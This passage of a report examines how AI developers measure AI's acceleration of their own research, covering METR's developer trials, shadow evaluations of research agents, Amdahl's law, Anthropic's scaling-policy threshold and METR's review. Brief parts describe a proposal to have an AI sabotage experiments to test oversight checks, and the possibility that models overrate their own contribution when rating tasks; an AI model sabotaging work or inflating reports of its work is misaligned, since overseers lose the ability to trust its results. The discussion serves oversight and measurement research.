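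The company had built the model and used both settings in its own products, but it still had to investigate why the model was failing. ARC Prize, too, had wrongly expected before the release that AI systems would need more moves than people even in games the systems could solve. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

A forecast made before training therefore has to assume a harness as well as a model. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) addresses a small part of this problem by predicting performance from both training compute and the amount of context in the prompt. But nobody has a similar formula for all the memory systems and tools that a developer's staff might invent next year. A change to how an internal model stores its notes could make it much better at research without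 any more training.

### Foreseeing research ability

Even a good forecast of a model's accuracy on each step could leave a developer unsure whether the model can complete a whole research task. Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will be 95 per cent accurate on each step of a 20-step task, which implies a 36 per cent success rate on the whole task. If the prediction is 2 percentage points too high, about the average error in the Apple experiments, the true success rate is 23 per cent. If it is 2 points too low, the true rate is 54 per cent.

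Steps in real research aren't independent, and agents can go back and fix mistakes. This makes research easier than the formula suggests, but it also creates another way for ability to jump. A model with 90 per cent accuracy per step completes the 20-step task 12 per cent of the time. If it learned to catch and correct four out of five of its mistakes, its effective accuracy would rise to 98 per cent and its success rate to 67 per cent. If smaller models never corrected their own mistakes, the developer couldn't predict that improvement by extrapolating from their results.

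These jumps may matter less for a whole project. AI research consists of thousands of tasks of different lengths and difficulties, and AI systems won't master them all at once. The jumps should partly average out, so AI's total contribution might rise fairly smoothly. This is plausible for work that people can divide up, such as writing code or running tests, but less so if a few tasks, such as choosing which experiments to run, are bottlenecks for everything else.

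A developer could check its forecasts for research tasks the way OpenAI checked its forecasts for GPT-4. It would also have to specify the harness, score individual steps and give the small models many attempts so that rare successes showed up. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training its large models, and that it hoped this would become a common goal. After several models, the developer would know the typical size of its forecasting errors, but a good record on familiar tasks would be weaker evidence about the first model able to do a new kind of research. The developer would still have to measure how much a new model speeds up its staff.

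## Experiments on how much AI speeds up research

Researchers can measure how much AI speeds people up by randomly allowing or forbidding its use on each task, then comparing how long the tasks take. METR ran this kind of experiment with software developers in early 2025 and found that AI slowed them down without their noticing.

### METR's randomised trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 experienced developers recruited from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks that a project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on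 each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19 per cent longer per task when they could use AI. They had forecast that it would cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent. Experts who read a description of the trial made even worse forecasts: 34 economists predicted a cut of 39 per cent, and 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38 per cent.

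The developers' impression contradicted the task times they had reported themselves. They were fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they couldn't judge the difference AI made, perhaps because nobody did the same task both with and without it. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster. Nate Rush, who helped run the trial, says in Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the reduced effort doesn't fully explain the gap.

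Saving 20 per cent of the time on a task would make someone 1.25 times as fast, while taking 19 per cent longer makes them 0.84 times as fast. The developers therefore overstated AI's effect by a factor of about 1.5. The earlier example, in which an AI developer estimated its distance from the self-sustaining threshold, assumed an error of the same size in each factor. Those estimates were as likely to be too low as too high, so their errors would tend to cancel out over many measurements. The error in METR's trial was a bias, so asking more people wouldn't remove it.

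The slowdown finding is now out of date. Becker and colleagues attributed the slowdown partly to conditions that don't apply everywhere, such as huge codebases that the developers already knew well. It also depended on the AI, which was so unreliable that the developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. An earlier trial at Google found the opposite. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of the company's engineers the same task, and those with AI took about 21 per cent less time, although the estimate was imprecise. On a set task, people lose some of the advantage they have on their own projects, where they know things that nobody has written down.

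Soon after its trial, METR (2025) wrote that its finding that people misjudge their own speedup was much more robust than its finding of a slowdown. That still seems right, but nobody has repeated the comparison with 2026 models, so people's errors might now be smaller, or people might even underestimate their speedup.

### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took an estimated 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, but METR believes the true speedup was probably larger than these estimates.

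The trial had become hard to run because developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours without AI and two with it, which is the kind of task METR needed. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the rules.

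Even the times were unreliable. Developers often worked on one task while an AI agent worked on another, so it was no longer clear how many hours to count toward each.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing people and tasks. The raw data give an overall speedup of about 6 per cent. The paper gets 20 per cent by deliberately choosing assumptions that favour a high speedup, and doesn't offer that as a best guess. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

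An AI company could avoid some of these problems by running the kind of trial that Cunningham and colleagues propose, since staff who refuse to work without AI might agree to work with last quarter's model. But the trial would have to be far more precise than METR's to distinguish their figure of 9 per cent per ECI point from the 15 per cent needed at the threshold. METR's interval for the 47 new developers was 24 percentage points wide, and narrowing it to six percentage points would take roughly 16 times as much data. The company would need less data if it compared models several ECI points apart, but it would then learn only the average effect over that range.

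### Speed and value

People can also be right about their speed and still overstate what AI adds. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported being three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how it asked.

METR explains the difference between speeding up tasks and contributing more with the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. The dashboard might have taken days without AI, so the time saving is large. But the researcher would never have spent days on it, because it isn't that important to the project. If AI makes unimportant work quick, people do more of it, and the average speedup across their tasks rises faster than their contribution.

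The value figures may be too high as well. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public output from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial or because they do different work. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so the survey is weak evidence about technical workers in general, and even weaker evidence about the staff of a frontier developer.

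### Research with a score to improve

Software development is only part of AI research. Anthropic also gives each new model a small research task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

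The figure of 52 measures how much faster the code ran, rather than how much faster anyone did research. Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and that nobody should read it as a speedup of real training runs. The comparison between models is more useful. In less than a year, models went from slightly worse than a person given most of a working day to far better.

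Anthropic then tried agents on the less mechanical problem of how well a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents reached 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

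In both tests, the agents had a number to increase and could quickly find out whether a change had helped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that real AI research often lacks these advantages, because the goals can be ambiguous and researchers may wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model.

Anthropic also tested its models' judgement more directly, by taking 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asking the models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5's step was rated better 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent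 of the time. The models seem to be getting better at catching mistakes, which could save a lot of time, but these results don't show that they could direct the research.

### Shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could run a whole project. They took the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. An agent worked on each question without seeing the original paper, whose authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

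One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model learned from. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, chips for experiments and full access to the web.

They did all of the engineering, from reviewing the literature and repairing broken computing environments to running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. Humans helped only with logistics, including fixing a bug in the harness, granting a 24-hour extension and asking for the papers to be rewritten more clearly. But the papers were bad. The researchers gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

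The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors' first ones, but gave up on them too fast. In the data project, the agent tried six approaches on small or artificial tests and rejected them all within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it concluded that no such detector could work and wrote a paper arguing this. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

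The two agents also made poor use of good advice. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished draft, rejected every version and raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding software to check whether the original harness had caused the failures. This agent found a more realistic dataset, but it used its whole budget in just over two days, and most of the same failures recurred.

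Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though papers this weak would probably have failed with other graders too. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They also couldn't test Anthropic's Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

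In forecasts made beforehand, twelve collaborators gave a median 30 per cent chance that the agents would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about technical obstacles expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. Most of these experts underestimated the agents' engineering, whereas experts in METR's first trial had expected too much of AI.

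The rejections are strong evidence that these agents couldn't yet replace a researcher, but weak evidence about how much the agents could speed up a researcher's work. An agent that produces nothing worth publishing on its own might still save a good researcher weeks of work. In the data project, for example, a person could have looked at the results after 14 hours and told the agent to continue with better data.

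### From writing code to releasing software

A study of software developers shows what can happen when AI speeds up some stages of a project much more than others. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated output after adopting every kind of tool available, from autocomplete to autonomous agents.

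| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither could replace any of the other, and higher values mean that they replace each other more easily.

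The following formula, a standard one in economics, shows how restrictive 0.25 is. It supposes that a stage depends equally on code (C) and human effort (H), each starting at 1:

output = (½ × C^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1 ÷ 0.25. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. If the amount of code becomes unlimited, output rises by only 26 per cent in total. Most of the benefit comes from the first doubling, and after that the developers need more reviewers to raise output much further.

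The study wasn't a randomised trial, and developers may adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy period, so Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Counting releases also misses any improvement in what each release contains. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, which can't release software directly. The 30 per cent figure therefore comes from the earlier kinds of tool.

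These bottlenecks might slow an AI company's research less, because automatic tests can check many changes to training code. But Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

### Amdahl's law

The earlier limits on research speed, such as 20 times when people still do 5 per cent of the work, assume that AI does its own share in no time at all. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, also covers AI that works at a limited speed. If AI speeds up a share f of the original working time by a factor of s, then

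project speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI now does 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. That part now takes eight days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days and is only about 3.6 times as fast overall.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | No limit on AI's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
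| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | no limit |

This could reconcile some very different claims about how much AI speeds up work. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that AI let them work up to 12 times as fast, while METR put the pace of the company's progress at about twice its earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast, the work overall would go about twice as fast. The staff may also have overestimated their speedup, as the developers in METR's experiment did.

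The table also shows that automating the last few per cent of the work matters more when AI is faster. If AI is ten times as fast as people, raising its share of the work from 95 to 99 per cent makes the project only a third faster. If AI is 100 times as fast, the same change makes the project three times as fast. A developer that keeps making its AI faster at work it already does would therefore see little benefit at first, but would get a larger speedup when AI takes over the rest.

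Tests of individual tasks could easily miss that jump. On a test of 100 equally long tasks, it would appear as a rise from 95 to 99 correct answers, and the models would seem to have little room left to improve. Even this small rise would appear only if the test covered the right work. If the last 5 per cent consists of choosing experiments and abandoning bad ideas, models might already score 100 per cent on a test of well-specified engineering tasks, and their score wouldn't change at all. Kirgis and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their agents, which completed the engineering but lacked judgement. A better way of deciding when to start again might have changed their results more than any improvement in coding.

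AI will probably help people with the remaining work before it can do that work itself, which would make the jump smaller because part of the gain would come earlier. For example, if AI does 95 per cent of the work 100 times as fast and doubles people's speed on the other 5 per cent, the project is already 29 times as fast.

Waiting for experiments could limit the speedup more than the work people still do. Suppose that experiments take 10 per cent of a project's original time and AI can't shorten them, while people do another 5 per cent and AI does the rest 100 times as fast. The project is then 6.3 times as fast as before. Cutting people's share to 1 per cent raises this to 8.4 times, an improvement of a third, whereas the same cut would roughly triple the speed if there were no experiments to wait for. The gain would be larger if AI researchers also found ways to learn as much from shorter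 experiments.

Different kinds of work will also reach full automation at different times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeed without help 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs, 35 per cent when launching them and 25 per cent when writing code to run finished models. This unevenness spreads the early speedups over time. It does less to make the final speedup gradual, because the last kind of work AI learns to do limits the project's speed until then.

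A developer would have to test whole projects to catch the change. It has plenty of unpublished research questions, so it could run a shadow evaluation on every new internal model. Each evaluation would need more than two projects, because a model that could complete 30 per cent of such projects would still fail both of two tests 49 per cent of the time. The developer would need nine projects, each graded by an expert, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

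## What developers measure about themselves

AI companies publish more and more figures on how much of their own work AI does. Most of these figures measure something easy to count, such as lines of code, and none directly measures whether a project has crossed the self-sustaining threshold.

### Code

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code.

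The share of code written by AI depends on what a company counts. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said it is 90 per cent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The 80 per cent figure covers only code that goes into production. It also leaves out some of the lines Claude wrote, and the other 20 per cent includes code that other software generated automatically. A ten-point gap between two companies might therefore be due only to different definitions.

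Anthropic counts how much code each engineer merges. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the count measures quantity rather than quality.

The two figures are also hard to reconcile. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80 per cent of it, the other 20 per cent is still 1.6 times everything the engineer merged that year. Engineers probably don't write more code themselves now than they did then, and one employee says they have written none for about five months. Either Claude's real share is well above 80 per cent, or much of the rest is automatically generated.

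More code doesn't always mean more AI research. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors in Anthropic's API (the service that lets other software use Claude) a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic cites the fixes as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so counting them as four years saved would greatly exaggerate how much faster the company is building models.

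The code share also has little room left to rise, so it might hardly move if Claude took over choosing experiments next year.

### Staff estimates and session records

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question was better than most because it asked only about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that developers overestimate their speedup.

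The 12-fold speedup that staff reported in October was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The later polls were informal Slack polls, so they aren't strictly comparable with the one in March. A steady bias wouldn't hide the trend, though nobody has checked whether the bias is steady. If people always overstated their speedup by half, a reported rise from 4 to 12 would mean a true rise from 2.7 to 8, which is still a threefold increase.

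Anthropic also measures how often coding sessions succeed, using records of the sessions rather than what staff remember. A copy of Claude reads each record and counts the session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

These sessions are real work, which makes them more relevant than a benchmark. However, people give AI different tasks as it improves, and Anthropic warns that such changes can move the rate in the short term. More worryingly, the success rate could rise because staff had stopped checking the code, since people who don't read it won't find mistakes to correct. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers increasingly depend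 on the models "even to perceive the world".

### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D work as of August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used an automation scale that Denain, Kwon and Ho of Epoch AI published the same year. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from start to finish after a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Claude was at least a collaborator, a lower level on the scale, in more than 90 per cent of the work.

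This index is more useful than the code share because it covers research as well as programming and separates helping from leading. But Anthropic's own models rated the tasks. If they overrate their own contribution, the index is too high, and if Anthropic changed the rating model between February and August, some of the rise may come from that change. The company could check the ratings by having researchers rate a random sample of the same tasks.

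Even a perfectly accurate rating wouldn't show how fast research is going. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law implies that the work as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be much larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if people spend a long time supervising it, and we can't tell which from the index.

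OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the research priorities. This claim about what AI can do falls short of claiming that AI could do all of the research for the same cost as human researchers.

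In the company's own data, a person also had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. This doesn't refute the announcement, because human interns need help too, and a count of interventions doesn't measure how long each one took.

OpenAI reports success and intervention by task length, which is more informative than a single average. If its agents began to finish week-long tasks alone, the change would show up in the longest category even if the average barely moved.

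### Anthropic's threshold for AI R&D

Some developers have also said in advance what level of AI research ability would call for stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, a project meets the threshold for automated AI R&D in either of two ways:

- **Replacement.** Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
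- **Dramatic acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, and automation of research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause, so that a continuation of the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

The replacement test corresponds to AI being able to do all of the research at human cost, loosely defined. The acceleration test requires an acceleration multiple of two, and a doubling that came only from hiring or buying chips wouldn't count. The new pace has to be double both the pace Anthropic would have expected and the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

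Neither test requires AI to do most of the R&D work or the project to cross the self-sustaining threshold. The code share and the index of work that Claude leads come closest to measuring the first of these. The condition about further acceleration comes closer to requiring the second, but it lets staff and chips keep growing. In Burtsev's model, a project just past the self-sustaining threshold speeds up by only about 4 per cent a year if its outside inputs stay constant. Anthropic could therefore cross that threshold and truthfully report for a long time afterwards that it hadn't met its own test.

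Doubling the overall pace of progress would also require more than doubling the pace of algorithmic progress, unless compute grew faster too. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together are worth a ninefold increase in compute. Two such years in one would be worth an 81-fold increase. If compute still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

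Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, gives a rough estimate of how much faster staff would have to work to triple the pace of algorithmic progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that research labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so algorithmic progress speeds up by the square root of the speedup in labour. Researchers would then have to work nine times as fast. Cotra thinks the figure after several months of faster progress is perhaps ten, because the easy discoveries run out sooner.

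By the same arithmetic, the fourfold productivity gain that staff reported in the March poll would double algorithmic progress but make overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast, well short of the twofold threshold. The 12-fold gain in the autumn polls would be enough to reach it. The square root is a simplification, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain.

The policy's wording also leaves room for disagreement. Anthropic meets the threshold if it *expects* a doubling and automation is a *plausible* cause, so someone who takes those words at face value will judge the threshold met sooner than someone who waits for proof.

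### METR's review of the February risk report

Anthropic judges how dangerous its models are in published risk reports. In February 2026, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not at or very close to the point of fully automating AI R&D, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. Its models had already reached the top of the scale on most of its autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

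METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found the survey to be weak evidence. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer people could choose was "Unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 per cent. The result would therefore have been the same whether all 16 respondents thought the chance was 45 per cent or 1 per cent.

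Five participants at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question again. METR counted this as a significant problem in its original review. An updated version of the review allows for Anthropic's expected corrections, but METR asks readers to use the original.

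METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only the high answers can bias a survey even without pressure. Some people may have misread the question and answered too low, and nobody asked them to reconsider.

The wording may have encouraged low answers as well. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level out or in, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that staff who hadn't used a model for long could judge how well it would perform with better tools.

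More fundamentally, METR disputed Anthropic's argument that the absence of full automation was enough to show that the risk was low. METR said progress could speed up enormously if AI did all of the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people still chose the direction of the research. The acceleration test in the July policy covers this case.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original risk report, METR would probably have disagreed. That is a serious problem for a developer judging an internal model, because nobody outside the company has used it yet. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it removed nothing from the text.

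### Anthropic's later findings

By August 2026, Anthropic had concluded in its next risk report that it still hadn't met the doubling threshold, but it wrote that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reports. Its clearest evaluations no longer registered improvements in its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

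The public version of Anthropic's report described AI's effect on the company's research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, expressed more doubt. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

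No method in this field can distinguish 1.97 from 2. The private version describes that uncertainty fairly, but a reader of only the public wording would have learned that the company was below the line, not that it might be on it. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

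In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This is a lower bound, so it doesn't rule out a doubling. The system card for a later Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, gave about 1.7, and adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. A developer that calculates its pace from released models alone may therefore report an acceleration that is already out of date.

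Anthropic's position also changed. In the prospectus for its stock market listing that autumn, the company said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. They may disagree about the data, but the words "expect" and "plausible" in the policy could explain much of the difference.

On 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". In the same post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its pace and where it stands against its policy. The report doesn't seem to have come out by the end of November. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI couldn't yet build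 its own successor but might be able to in the near future, which doesn't answer the question about the doubling.

### Better indicators

In its May review, METR suggested two simple additions: tracking algorithmic efficiency over time and tracking spending on the various inputs to AI R&D. Cunningham and colleagues want developers to publish both. For surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording, and either an option for chances below 1 per cent or letting people write in any percentage.

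Chan and colleagues proposed a broader set of measures in 2026, which Bodkin and colleagues summarise. Developers would track how well AI does on R&D tests, how fast compute efficiency improves and what staff think. To test their oversight, they would direct an AI system to subvert the research, for instance by sabotaging experiments, and see whether the normal checks caught it. They would also review past defects to see how serious each one was, how long it went unnoticed and whether a person or an AI had reviewed the work.

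Bodkin and colleagues object that measures like these lag behind events and that nobody has said what value should make a company stop. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set limits for the automation figures they publish. The criticism is fair, but precise limits have their own drawback. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion people are worried about. A limit of 50 per cent on the share of work that Claude leads would be easy to apply, but a project could cross the self-sustaining threshold at 30 per cent or still be short of it at 90 per cent.

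Their own proposal is for an independent auditor to pick an important experiment or change and have the people responsible explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, development of that part would stop until they could. The audits wouldn't measure the pace of progress, but they would address a weakness in nearly all the other indicators, which is that researchers who no longer understand what their AI systems did can't reliably say how much those systems contributed.

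### Incentives to overstate and understate

A company that wants investors has a reason to make its AI look powerful. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its figures on code and productivity in June 2026, just as it was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Anthropic included caveats that an advertisement would have left out, but news outlets repeated the eightfold increase in code more readily than the warning that this figure overstates the gain in productivity.

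Warnings of danger can serve the same purpose. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* treats Anthropic's November announcement that it would delay training its next model as publicity, and notes that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, but this is weak evidence of a motive, since index funds had to buy the stock the same day. The point about the date is a good one, because outsiders can't check a delay to a training run they can't see.

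Companies also have reasons to understate their estimates. For a company that meets the threshold in Anthropic's policy, the planned precautions include ambitious research on security, logs of all critical AI development, and risk reports that an outside expert reviews. Meeting the threshold would also invite questions from regulators and rivals. A company in this position might prefer its estimate to fall just below two rather than just above, and it could get that result without lying because the estimate depends on many reasonable choices about baselines and models.

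A company can face legal risk both for false statements in a prospectus and for failing to mention a danger that later occurs. The phrase "may imminently meet" avoids both risks because it warns investors without committing the company to a measurement.

The same company can therefore have reasons to exaggerate its productivity and to play down how close it is to a threshold, sometimes in the same month. So an analyst can't correct for this by adjusting every figure in one direction. Letting outsiders see the data is only a partial remedy, because commercial secrecy limits what they can pass on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

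## METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR's staff study its internal research data and interview its employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR published its conclusions on 5 November. No outside group has seen more of a frontier developer's own evidence on this question, and METR still couldn't give a precise answer.

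### What METR could see

According to METR's list, quoted by thezvi, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. It worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believes know more than anyone else at the company about measuring Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and excluded some topics from the interviews.

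METR therefore had much of the data that Cunningham and colleagues want developers to publish. The list doesn't mention a trial that gave comparable teams models of different ability, but the detailed version, which Anthropic redacted, may include one. Without such a trial, METR would have had to infer AI's effect from trends and from what staff told it.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. That gives METR some reason to stay on good terms with them. METR still criticised Anthropic in a second review published the same day, finding that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

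### The doubled pace

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR says in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* that the company made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

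Based on everything it saw, METR also thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

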